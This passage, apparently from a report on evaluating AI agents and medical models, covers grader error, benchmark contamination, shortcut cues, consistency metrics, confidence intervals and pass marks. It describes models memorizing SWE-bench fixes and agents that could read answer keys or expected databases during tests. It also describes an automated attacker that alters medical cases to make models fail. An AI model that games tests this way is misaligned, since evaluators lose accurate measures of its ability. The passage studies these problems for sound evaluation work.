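|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 3.4 points |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 7.5 points |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 15 points |

If *s* equals *f*, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

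Even a good grader may not be good enough for a strict standard. The tester estimated *s* from 200 known good solutions, which leaves a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. If *s* is really 0.97, the observed rate of 93.3% implies that the agent handles 95.8% of cases correctly. If *s* is 0.93, the implied share is slightly above 100%, which is impossible. The agent's error rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than 4%. A mistake in *f* hardly matters for an agent this good, because it produces so little incorrect work that the grader could pass.

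The values of *s* and *f* must also come from similar work. τ-bench's grader passes 38% of an empty agent's attempts, but it would catch a much larger share of the failures by an agent that makes wrong payments. The 10.7% wrongly rejected in the study by Dong and colleagues can't be used for *s*, because it is a share of recorded failures, not of correct work. At that rate, the grader in the example with 600 recorded failures rejected 64 of 464 correct attempts, or 14%. With 100 recorded failures, it would have rejected about 1%.

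For a system that rarely fails, it's usually better to have experts check all the recorded failures than to rely on the formula. In the refund example, that means reading 67 conversations. The passes are harder to check, because fewer than two of the 933 are wrong and a random sample of 100 would probably miss them. The tester can instead start with the passes that involve the largest payments, where a mistake would cost the most.

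## Checking for shortcuts and leaked test questions

Even perfect grading doesn't show how a system arrived at a correct answer. A bug fix that a coding agent recalls from its training data passes the same tests as one it worked out, but recall won't help it fix new bugs. A *shortcut* is a method that produces the right answer in a test but wouldn't work in real use. Some shortcuts come from *contamination*, which means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data or accessible to it during the test.

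| How a system can score well without the ability | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It memorized the questions | Compare its scores on questions from before and after its training data end, or prompt it to complete a test question | It does worse on newer questions of equal difficulty, or supplies details that the prompt didn't contain |
| It can reach the answers during the test | Search the logs for what it opened, then block access and rerun | It opened the answer before giving it |
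| The answer options give the answer away | Show the options without the question, or change the options | It beats chance without the question, or fails once the familiar options are gone |
| It doesn't use the image | Remove the image, or swap in one that changes the right answer | It beats chance without the image, or gives the same answer after the swap |

### Memorized questions

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

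The faulty tests helped to reveal the memorization, because some of them require a detail that the task description never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests check for a parameter called "edit_only" in the web software Django, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best reported score had risen in the previous six months.

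OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. It gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much specific information the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or exact wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview output the changed code with its line numbers when given only a task's identifier.

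Some of the published examples are weaker evidence of memorization. In one, GPT-5.2 received the hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when there is no username, which almost describes the fix. Only an extra condition about a missing password suggests that the model had memorized it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of contaminated tasks or estimate how many points they added, so nobody can correct the old scores.

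Comparing scores on older and newer questions can show roughly how much leaked questions raise scores. This no longer works for SWE-bench Verified, because all its tasks come from a collection published in 2023 and current models could have seen any of them. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with medical questions based on published case reports. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from the period its training data covered, and nearly 10 points lower on cases published afterwards.

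GPT-5 may have memorized the older reports, or the newer cases may involve treatments that it never learned about. Wang and colleagues don't separate these causes. A tester could ask physicians which of the newer questions require recent knowledge, then score the rest separately. If the model still does worse on the rest than on the older ones, memorization is the more likely explanation. In either case, a certifier should use the lower score, because every real patient will arrive after the training data end.

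*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used exams with restricted access and found no sign of substantial contamination in two date-based checks. However, it couldn't rule out that models had learned from paraphrased questions in revision materials.

### Answers within reach during the test

Even an agent that hasn't memorized the answer may be able to look it up during the test. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are on public GitHub pages, so an agent with internet access could find them. If the agent's copy of the project includes later versions in its stored history, the agent could find the fix there without going online. The refund agent could look up the expected final database if its test environment kept that database in a folder the agent can read.

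A benchmark's builder can delete the later history, block the internet and keep the answers on another machine. But a triage assistant that consults current guidelines at work needs web access in the test too, and could use it to look up the answers. Writing new questions doesn't prevent this, because their source material may already be public. LiveClin's cases come from open-access reports, which a system could find by searching for the symptoms.

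If web access has to stay on, the tester can read the logs to see which pages the system opened. Comparing scores with and without access is less conclusive, since a system that loses access also loses manuals it was allowed to use. The tester can also put a false answer key containing a few distinctive mistakes where the system has no reason to look. If those mistakes appear in the system's work, it copied them from the key.

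### Cues in the answer options

A multiple-choice exam gives a model a short list that includes the right answer, which a patient never gives the triage assistant. The model may pick the option that usually goes with the symptoms without checking that it fits. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A model that has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing, while one that relies on familiar pairings will tend to choose a wrong option. A clinician reviewed every altered question and confirmed that the new option was the only correct answer in 68, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

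PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* reports that the study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and asked each to reason step by step. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports six wrong answers for DeepSeek and 26 for Meta's Llama. These figures are probably the drop in correct answers from the original questions, not total errors, because 26 of 68 is 38%, which matches the largest reported drop in accuracy. All six models are now well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but a tester can repeat the method on any exam.

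Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested whether the wrong options in multiple-choice questions help a model guess the right one. They used 175 questions from NEJM, an image-based benchmark named after the medical journal, that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so random guessing should score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20.0%. The original options had therefore helped it guess. The same set of options may have appeared in its training data, or the other diagnoses on the list may have made the right one easier to infer.

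With the images present, the same replacement of wrong options with irrelevant ones raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. The score depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are, even when the images and correct answers stay the same, so a certifier can't treat 66.3% as the share of such images that GPT-5 interprets correctly.

The evidence that models rely on the order of the options is weaker. When the options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the images and 8 more with them. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's reliance on the answer's position and suggest that the gain may be due to chance. The two changes are similar in size, so chance could explain both.

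Multiple-choice options can also mislead a model. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on six scenarios from real patients, with and without answer options. The verdict differed in 16 of the 42 comparisons. In ten of these the system passed only without the options, and in six only with them. On one neck case, all seven systems passed without the options, but only one passed with them. Several of the wrong options in the benchmark were mistakes that systems had made when answering freely, which may have made systems more likely to choose them.

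Each system answered each version only once, and a system can pass and then fail the same question. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format has a real effect because 16 differences in 42 comparisons is clearly more than zero. But the 16 should be compared with the number of verdicts that change when the same version is repeated. The neck case is better evidence of a format effect, because all six changes went in the same direction.

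### Images that a model doesn't need

A first check is to remove all the images from a benchmark and see how many of its questions need them. When Gu and colleagues did this, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM benchmark, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the similar JAMA benchmark. A high score on the JAMA questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images. This is a fault in the benchmark, not the model, since answering from a sufficient description is legitimate.

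The 175 questions that need the image are a better test of the model, and GPT-5's score of 37.7% on them without images is a warning sign. The prompt encouraged guessing by telling models to answer only with one of the options. GPT-4o mostly refused anyway and scored 3.4%. Refusing to interpret a missing scan would be the right response in a clinic, so a certifier should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

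Swapping the image is more informative than removing it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a different answer option, so the right answer changed while the text stayed the same.

| Model | Correct with original image | Correct with swapped image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 135.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 128.3% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 129.2% |
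| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 109.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 78.4% |

Gu and colleagues emphasize the drops of more than 30 points, which they take as evidence that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. Adding each model's two scores together also suggests a more favorable reading. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one of them, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it got both versions right in at least 35% of cases, which it could only do by using the image.

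GPT-4o's score rose slightly after the swap, which could suggest stability, but its results are also consistent with never using the image. The size of a drop is hard to interpret without the scores before and after the swap.

### Telling a shortcut from a harder question

A developer whose model does badly on altered questions can object, often reasonably, that the new questions are harder or ambiguous. If an exam asks for the best next step but no longer lists it, the second best may still be defensible, and a doctor might choose it over "None of the other answers". Ruling out every option also takes more work than recognizing a good one. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their swapped images may be harder to read than the originals.

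In the study by Bedi and colleagues, a clinician's review for ambiguity removed about a third of the questions. The review doesn't show whether the remaining 68 had become harder. DeepSeek lost only six answers on them, so most were clearly answerable. That small loss doesn't rule out added difficulty, because a stronger model would also do better on harder questions.

To measure the added difficulty, the tester can give the original questions to one group of clinicians and the altered ones to another. The tester should also write new questions of the same kind, which the model can't have seen, and alter those in the same way. Suppose the results are as follows. (All figures are invented.)

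| Who answers | Original version | Altered version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, public questions | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| Model, new questions | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Model, public questions | 92% | 70% | 22 points |

Clinicians score 8 points lower after the questions are altered, so the alteration does make them harder. The model's score drops by about as much when new questions are altered. It drops by 12 points more than that when public questions are altered, most likely because the originals were in its training data.

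If the model's score dropped by 22 points on both the public and the new questions, the model would probably be relying on cues that multiple-choice questions have in general. Memory couldn't explain the drop on questions the model had never seen, and difficulty would explain only about 8 points of it. If the clinicians lost 22 points as well, the developer's objection would be right. The comparison depends on the new questions matching the public ones in topic and difficulty, and on clinicians and models finding the same changes hard, which they may not.

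### New, private and altered questions

LiveClin uses new questions to prevent contamination, with an update planned every six months. For the first edition, Wang and colleagues collected case reports published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into a series of questions that follow the patient from arrival to long-term treatment, and a second copy of o3 critiqued the drafts until they met a set standard. After automatic screening, 239 physicians checked the questions and rejected any with a possible flaw. The finished edition has 1,407 cases with 6,605 questions. The best of 26 models had a case accuracy of 35.7%, lower than that of senior physicians.

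The physicians' work took 1,772 hours and cost about $42,000, or $30 per final case. That is cheap for a medical benchmark, mainly because the physicians earned $24 an hour. Using o3 to write and screen the questions also kept the cost down, but it may have given o3, one of the best-scoring models, an advantage.

LiveClin's data are public, and a model built in 2026 may have been trained on case reports from early 2025. A certifier has to compare the edition's date with the end of each model's training data, because the same edition can be new to one model but not to another.

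Each new edition also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the triage assistant scores 80% one year and 78% the next, the assistant may be worse or the questions may be harder. The tester can find out by running an unchanged older system on both editions. If the older system falls from 80% to 75%, the new edition is about five points harder, and the assistant has probably improved. This works only if the older system is still available and hadn't memorized the first edition.

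A private test set avoids leakage without constant rewriting of the questions, but outsiders can't inspect it. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro shows why inspection matters. The benchmark, Scale AI's successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 1,865 tasks divided among public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as a replacement after finding less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

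OpenAI later examined the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 to be. Most of the faults were in the tests or task descriptions and had nothing to do with leakage. OpenAI could find them because it could read the tasks, but outsiders couldn't find the same faults in a hidden set because they would see only the scores.

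Testing can also leak private questions. Sharma and colleagues published four of ClinEdge's 32 cases and held back 28, because a case tests memory once its answer is public. But they ran all 32 on the companies' consumer products, so the companies have already received the hidden questions, though not the answers. The researchers also saved every conversation at a link and say anyone can replay them all, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 28 cases secret. A certifier who wants to reuse a private set should run it on a system that keeps no record of the questions, or get a contract that forbids training on them.

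Altering existing questions is the remedy that takes the least work. For the refund agent, the tester could change the names, dates and amounts in a public task, and change one rule in the policy so that the right decision changes. An agent that had memorized the task would still apply the old rule. If every system gets the same variants, their scores remain comparable, but publishing the variants lets developers train on them. Generating different variants for each system prevents this, but may give one system a harder test than another.

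An AI model can also search for changes to a test case that make the tested model fail. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an automated attacker that takes a case the tested model handled correctly and adds a distracting story, a misleading suggestion or a physiologically impossible detail to make the model break a specific rule written by physicians. The attacks exposed weaknesses in all six leading models tested on 192 HealthBench cases. Because the attacker designs each change to cause a failure, its success rate can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail with ordinary patients.

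Keeping test questions private limits outside scrutiny. To reduce this problem, a certifier can have an independent auditor read a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share that are faulty. The test's owner can also release questions when it retires them so that outsiders can check the quality of past tests, though someone has to pay for replacement questions.

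## Consistency, sample size and the pass mark

Suppose the refund agent passed 90% of its test attempts, the grader made no mistakes and no questions leaked. The insurer still doesn't know whether the agent would handle the same request correctly tomorrow, how far its true pass rate might be from 90%, or whether 90% is good enough.

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues turned this randomness off where possible, but results still varied between runs because of factors such as rounding differences and server load. They ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Newer models were much more accurate, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only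 slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### Success once and success every time

The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. For the refund agent, *p* is 0.9.

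| Attempts (*k*) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43% |

pass@k suits a programmer who can request eight patches, test them all and keep one that works. The refund agent gets one attempt per passenger, and the airline can't easily take back a wrong payment. If eight passengers make the same request, the agent has only a 43% chance of handling all eight correctly.

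These formulas assume that every task is equally hard for the agent, so they can be badly wrong when failures cluster on certain tasks. Three invented agents with the same 90% average illustrate this.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 90% of the time | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always passes half the tasks, passes the others 80% of the time | over 99.99% | 58% |
| Always passes 90% of the tasks, never passes the others | 90% | 90% |

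All three agents would make about 100 errors in 1,000 similar conversations. An airline could cope best with the agent that always fails the same tasks. If those are all group bookings, for example, staff can handle them and leave the rest to the agent. Staff can't do this with the agent that fails every task 10% of the time, because its errors aren't limited to certain types of request.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) computes each measure separately for each task, then averages the results. If an agent passes a task in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. For 8 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 4, that is 70/210, or 33%. Simply raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, and this method overestimates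 pass^k on average.

Failures cluster heavily in real results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times with a simulated customer.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
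| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task on each attempt, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row about 0.03% of the time. It did so on 48% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt was almost three times as high. The simulated customers were always cooperative, so real ones would probably make the results less consistent.

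Some failures recur on a whole category of tasks. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Repeating a task word for word tests only part of consistency, because passengers phrase the same request in many ways. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times on each of 18 models and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all.

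The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy on single answers became large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on whole families, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

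GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4% because its errors recurred on the same questions. They clustered much less across the versions in a family. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between versions was only 0.09 to 0.20, so a tester can't assume that a model that passes one wording will pass the next.

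Consistency also depended on how much reasoning the models did before answering. At low rather than maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 91.7% to 79.3% on single answers and from 67.6% to 35.3% on whole families. A certificate should therefore state the effort setting, since an airline might lower it to save money.

The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. It also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody measured how consistent people are on these questions. People answered one version of each question, once, and were right 90.8% of the time. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

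### Errors that compound across an evaluation

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong because of the tasks, the simulated users or the grader. Caban models how these faults combine by giving each part a validity between 0 and 1. *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the construct, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and *V*₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. The validity of the whole evaluation is at most *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃. For example, validities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 limit the whole evaluation to 0.42. Caban advises against basing consequential deployment decisions on an evaluation with a product of 0.5 or less, unless independent evidence supports it.

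For τ-bench, Caban estimates *V*₁ at 0.62. *V*₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Multiplying *V*₁ by *V*₂ gives 0.55 for the first group and just under 0.50 for the second, before any loss from grading. Caban gives no value for *V*₃ because a program does the grading by comparing databases, so there is no disagreement between raters to measure.

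These numbers are very rough. The 0.62 comes from τ-bench's airline tasks and the other two figures from its retail tasks, so the products describe neither set. Multiplying also assumes that the parts fail independently, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. Some errors offset each other, as when easy simulated customers raise a score and a faulty grader lowers it. An insurer therefore can't multiply the refund agent's 90% by 0.55 to get its true success rate. The formula does fit Kane's point that strength in one part of an evaluation can't make up for weakness in another.

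### How many cases a test needs

Even a valid test gives only an estimate, because different cases would have given a slightly different score. For a pass rate *p* from *n* independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the refund agent passes 90% of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.8% to 94.2%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 3,500.

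*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the confidence interval formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. If an agent passes 30 out of 30, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 30 cases are enough to rule out any failures. The Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues use for scores at or near 100%, gives 89% to 100%.

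Related cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each family and *r* is the correlation within a family. With four versions per family and correlations of 0.09 to 0.20, the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam provide about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones.

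Results from repeated attempts at one task are strongly related, so treating them as independent understates the standard error, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, with success rates spread between 0% and 100%. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 7.3 points when they accounted for having only 20 tasks. Trying 400 different tasks once each would give a true standard error of about 2.5 points with the same number of runs, though a tester would still need to repeat some tasks to measure consistency. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles related cases by resampling whole groups instead of single results.

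### What zero errors can prove

If a system makes serious errors at a rate of *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. It falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% bound on the error rate after a test with no errors is about 3/*n*. An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still fail it about one time in seven.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If a grader misses a fifth of serious errors, 1,000 clean results are equivalent to only 800 from a grader that misses none.

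Suppose the triage assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month and 5% of them, or 2,500, involve an emergency. A serious error here means telling someone with an emergency to stay at home.

| Emergencies tested without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 or 8 |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 1 |

A test of 1,000 ordinary users would include only about 50 emergencies, so a system with a perfect result could still make 150 serious errors a month.

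The claim for the triage assistant also allows it to under-triage at most 2% of emergencies, including less serious errors such as advising a same-day appointment. In a test of 1,000 emergencies, it can under-triage no more than 12, or 1.2%, to support this claim with 95% confidence. With 13, the upper confidence bound rises above 2%. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would still fail this test by chance about one time in five. The maker can reduce that risk by using a larger test.

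### Testing fewer tasks

Developers need new results after every change to the model or prompt, and running thousands of agent tasks each time is expensive. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues used ten benchmarks to compare 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks before running the agent. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as topic and length, then takes tasks from each category in turn. Running a coding agent on 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen this way, cost $47 instead of $225 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result.

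That is a favorable example. A random sample of 100 of those tasks would usually score within about 8 points of the full benchmark, and the category method had the lowest typical error on only five of the ten benchmarks. The 0.8 points are also the difference from the full benchmark score, not from the agent's success at real work.

A different method, in which a language model picks the tasks that look hardest, is better at finding failures. The agent failed 53.0% of those tasks, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. This helps a developer who wants to fix mistakes, or a certifier who wants to reject a bad agent with fewer tests. But the method makes the agent's success rate look like 47% instead of 73%, so it shouldn't be used to estimate that rate.

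A certifier who tests fewer tasks loses most of the evidence about rare errors. If a system makes no serious errors in 500 cases, the upper bound on its serious error rate is 0.6%. If it makes none in 100 cases, the bound is 3%, regardless of how the certifier chose them. A subset may also leave out small groups of users, and a developer who can predict which tasks will be selected can prepare for them. Subsets are therefore better for checking updates between certifications than for the certification itself.

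### Setting the pass mark

Statistics can show whether a system is above a pass mark, but people have to decide where the mark should be. Professional exams often use the Angoff method, in which a panel of experts imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. If the panel's average estimates for four questions are 95%, 80%, 70% and 55%, the pass mark is their mean, 75%.

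The method depends on experts knowing what borderline candidates find hard, but their experience is with human candidates. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people found hardest tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. Their questions were written to make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, a model could make errors that no doctor would make, offset them by answering questions that most doctors miss, and pass with a total that would indicate competence in a person. This is a problem for proposals to license clinical AI by an exam threshold. A panel can reduce it by naming some cases, such as a sudden severe headache, that the system must always get right.

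A *non-inferiority* test compares the system with clinicians directly. The tester sets a margin in advance for how much worse the system may be, and the system passes only if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below that margin. Suppose nurses under-triage 30 of 1,000 emergencies and the assistant under-triages 34 of another 1,000. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 1.7. The assistant passes if the margin is two points and fails if it is one. In a service handling 2,500 emergencies a month, each extra point of margin allows up to 25 more people to be under-triaged each month.

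A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. If nurses miss 3 of 100 emergencies and the assistant misses 6 of 100, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the assistant's true miss rate could be almost nine percentage points higher. A developer who relied on this standard would benefit from running a small study, because small studies are less likely to detect a real difference.

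A pass mark can also limit harm weighted by severity. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. On this scale, minor violations in 10% of tasks are as bad as severe ones in 2.5%, which an insurer may not accept. The insurer could set two limits for the refund agent, one on the expected loss per 1,000 conversations and one on the rate of very large mistaken payments. The airline could also have its payment software block any refund above $1,000 that a person has not approved, which, if the block works, would do more to prevent very large mistakes than thousands of clean test results.

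The right pass mark also depends on whether someone checks the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent failing unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Averages that hide a dangerous subgroup

Suppose the triage assistant passes its test with exactly 12 under-triaged emergencies out of 1,000. (All figures are invented.)

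| Age of user | Emergencies tested | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 900 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 75 and over | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **12** | **1.2%** |

The overall error rate meets the 2% limit, but the rate for older users is 6% (six errors in 100 cases). With so few cases, the true rate for this group could be over 11%. If it were 2%, six or more errors would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

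Averages can mislead buyers. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 has a slightly higher overall average than GPT-5.4, but it succeeded on travel and hotel bookings only 50% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. An airline that chose by the average would probably pick the worse agent for its purpose.

A certifier can require every important group to meet the limit separately, but each group then needs enough cases. Even if the system makes no errors, it takes about 150 emergencies per group to show that its error rate is below 2%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups all meet the limit and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The certifier should therefore name the groups before the test and respond to a bad result by collecting more cases from that group, not by dismissing it as chance.

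### Which humans to compare with

A non-inferiority test requires a human standard, and "as good as a doctor" could mean as good as the median doctor, the best doctor, or whatever care the user would otherwise get. The median is stricter than the standard for people, since half of all practicing doctors are below it and licensing exams require only minimum competence.

There are reasons to hold an AI system to a higher standard than a doctor. A licensed doctor has also completed years of supervised practice that the exam doesn't measure. An AI assistant with a blind spot repeats the mistake with every user, not just one doctor's patients, and has no colleague with different habits to catch it.

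Comparing an assistant with the best clinicians makes sense if it would replace them. Otherwise, that standard can exclude an assistant that would reduce harm. Suppose the best nurses under-triage 1% of emergencies, a typical nurse on a telephone line 3%, people who decide alone 12%, and the assistant 4%. If 600 of every 1,000 users with an emergency would otherwise have called the nurse line and 400 would have decided alone, the assistant would reduce the number of under-triaged emergencies from 66 to 40, despite doing worse than the best nurses.

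| Users with an emergency | Under-triaged without the assistant | Under-triaged with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 who would have called a nurse | 18 | 24 |
| 400 who would have decided alone | 48 | 16 |
| **Total** | **66** | **40** |

The assistant fails when compared with either the best nurses or typical ones, yet it prevents 26 errors per 1,000 emergencies. The care otherwise available is therefore the most relevant comparison when deciding whether to allow the assistant at all. But the total is a net figure that includes six additional errors among people who would have called a nurse. A regulator could avoid those errors and keep most of the benefit by requiring the assistant to send users to the nurse line whenever the line is open.

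This standard sets a low bar where care is poor, which could give a health service an excuse not to improve it. The figures also go out of date if the nurse line closes because people have started using the assistant instead. A regulator could combine the comparison with a fixed minimum that applies everywhere, and remeasure what users would otherwise do each time the certificate comes up for renewal.

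The human score also depends on the test conditions. A nurse reading a typed case can't hear that the caller is short of breath or ask a relative what happened, so nurses will probably do worse on the test than at work. An assistant that matches nurses on typed cases may still be worse than the nurse phone line it replaces.

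## Comparing agents' scores with their results at work

A pass mark protects the refund agent's insurer only if agents that reach it also make few costly mistakes at work. Testers check for this link, called criterion validity, by comparing test scores with an outside measure of success. For agents, most of the evidence so far comes from programming and freelance projects.

### Choosing a measure and collecting pairs

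The outside measure should match the claim. The insurer's claim is about money lost per 1,000 conversations, so auditors could check a random sample of real conversations against the policy and add up the wrong payments. Counting complaints would cost less but would miss the errors that cost the airline most, because passengers who receive too much money have no reason to complain.

The tester also has to decide how good the work must be. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models scored 7, or "usable without edits", on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of scoring 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. A benchmark score of 65% would therefore be accurate if the work only had to be usable, but too high if it had to be superior.

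Next, the tester needs paired results. One option is to have several agents take the benchmark and then do supervised work with the same settings, so that each agent has a test score and a work result. The other is to have outside experts judge the same work that the benchmark's grader scored, so that each piece of work has two grades. This requires only one agent, but it checks only the grading, because the tasks and setting are still the benchmark's. Either way, the people who judge the work shouldn't know the benchmark results, which could influence them.

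When each system has both a test score and a result at work, the tester can correlate the two sets of results to check whether they rank the systems in the same order. The tester can also subtract each test score from the matching work result to see how much higher or lower the system performs at work.

### Few systems, similar systems and unreliable judges

A correlation based on few systems is imprecise. If six agents show a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and work results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98.

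It also depends on how much the systems differ. Models from 2023 and 2026 are so far apart that almost any two tests will rank them the same way, whereas a buyer has to choose among the current leaders. Let *r* be the correlation among all systems, and let *u* be the spread of scores among the leaders divided by the spread among all systems. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leaders is

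*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* is 0.9 and the leaders' scores are a quarter as spread out, the correlation among them is only 0.46.

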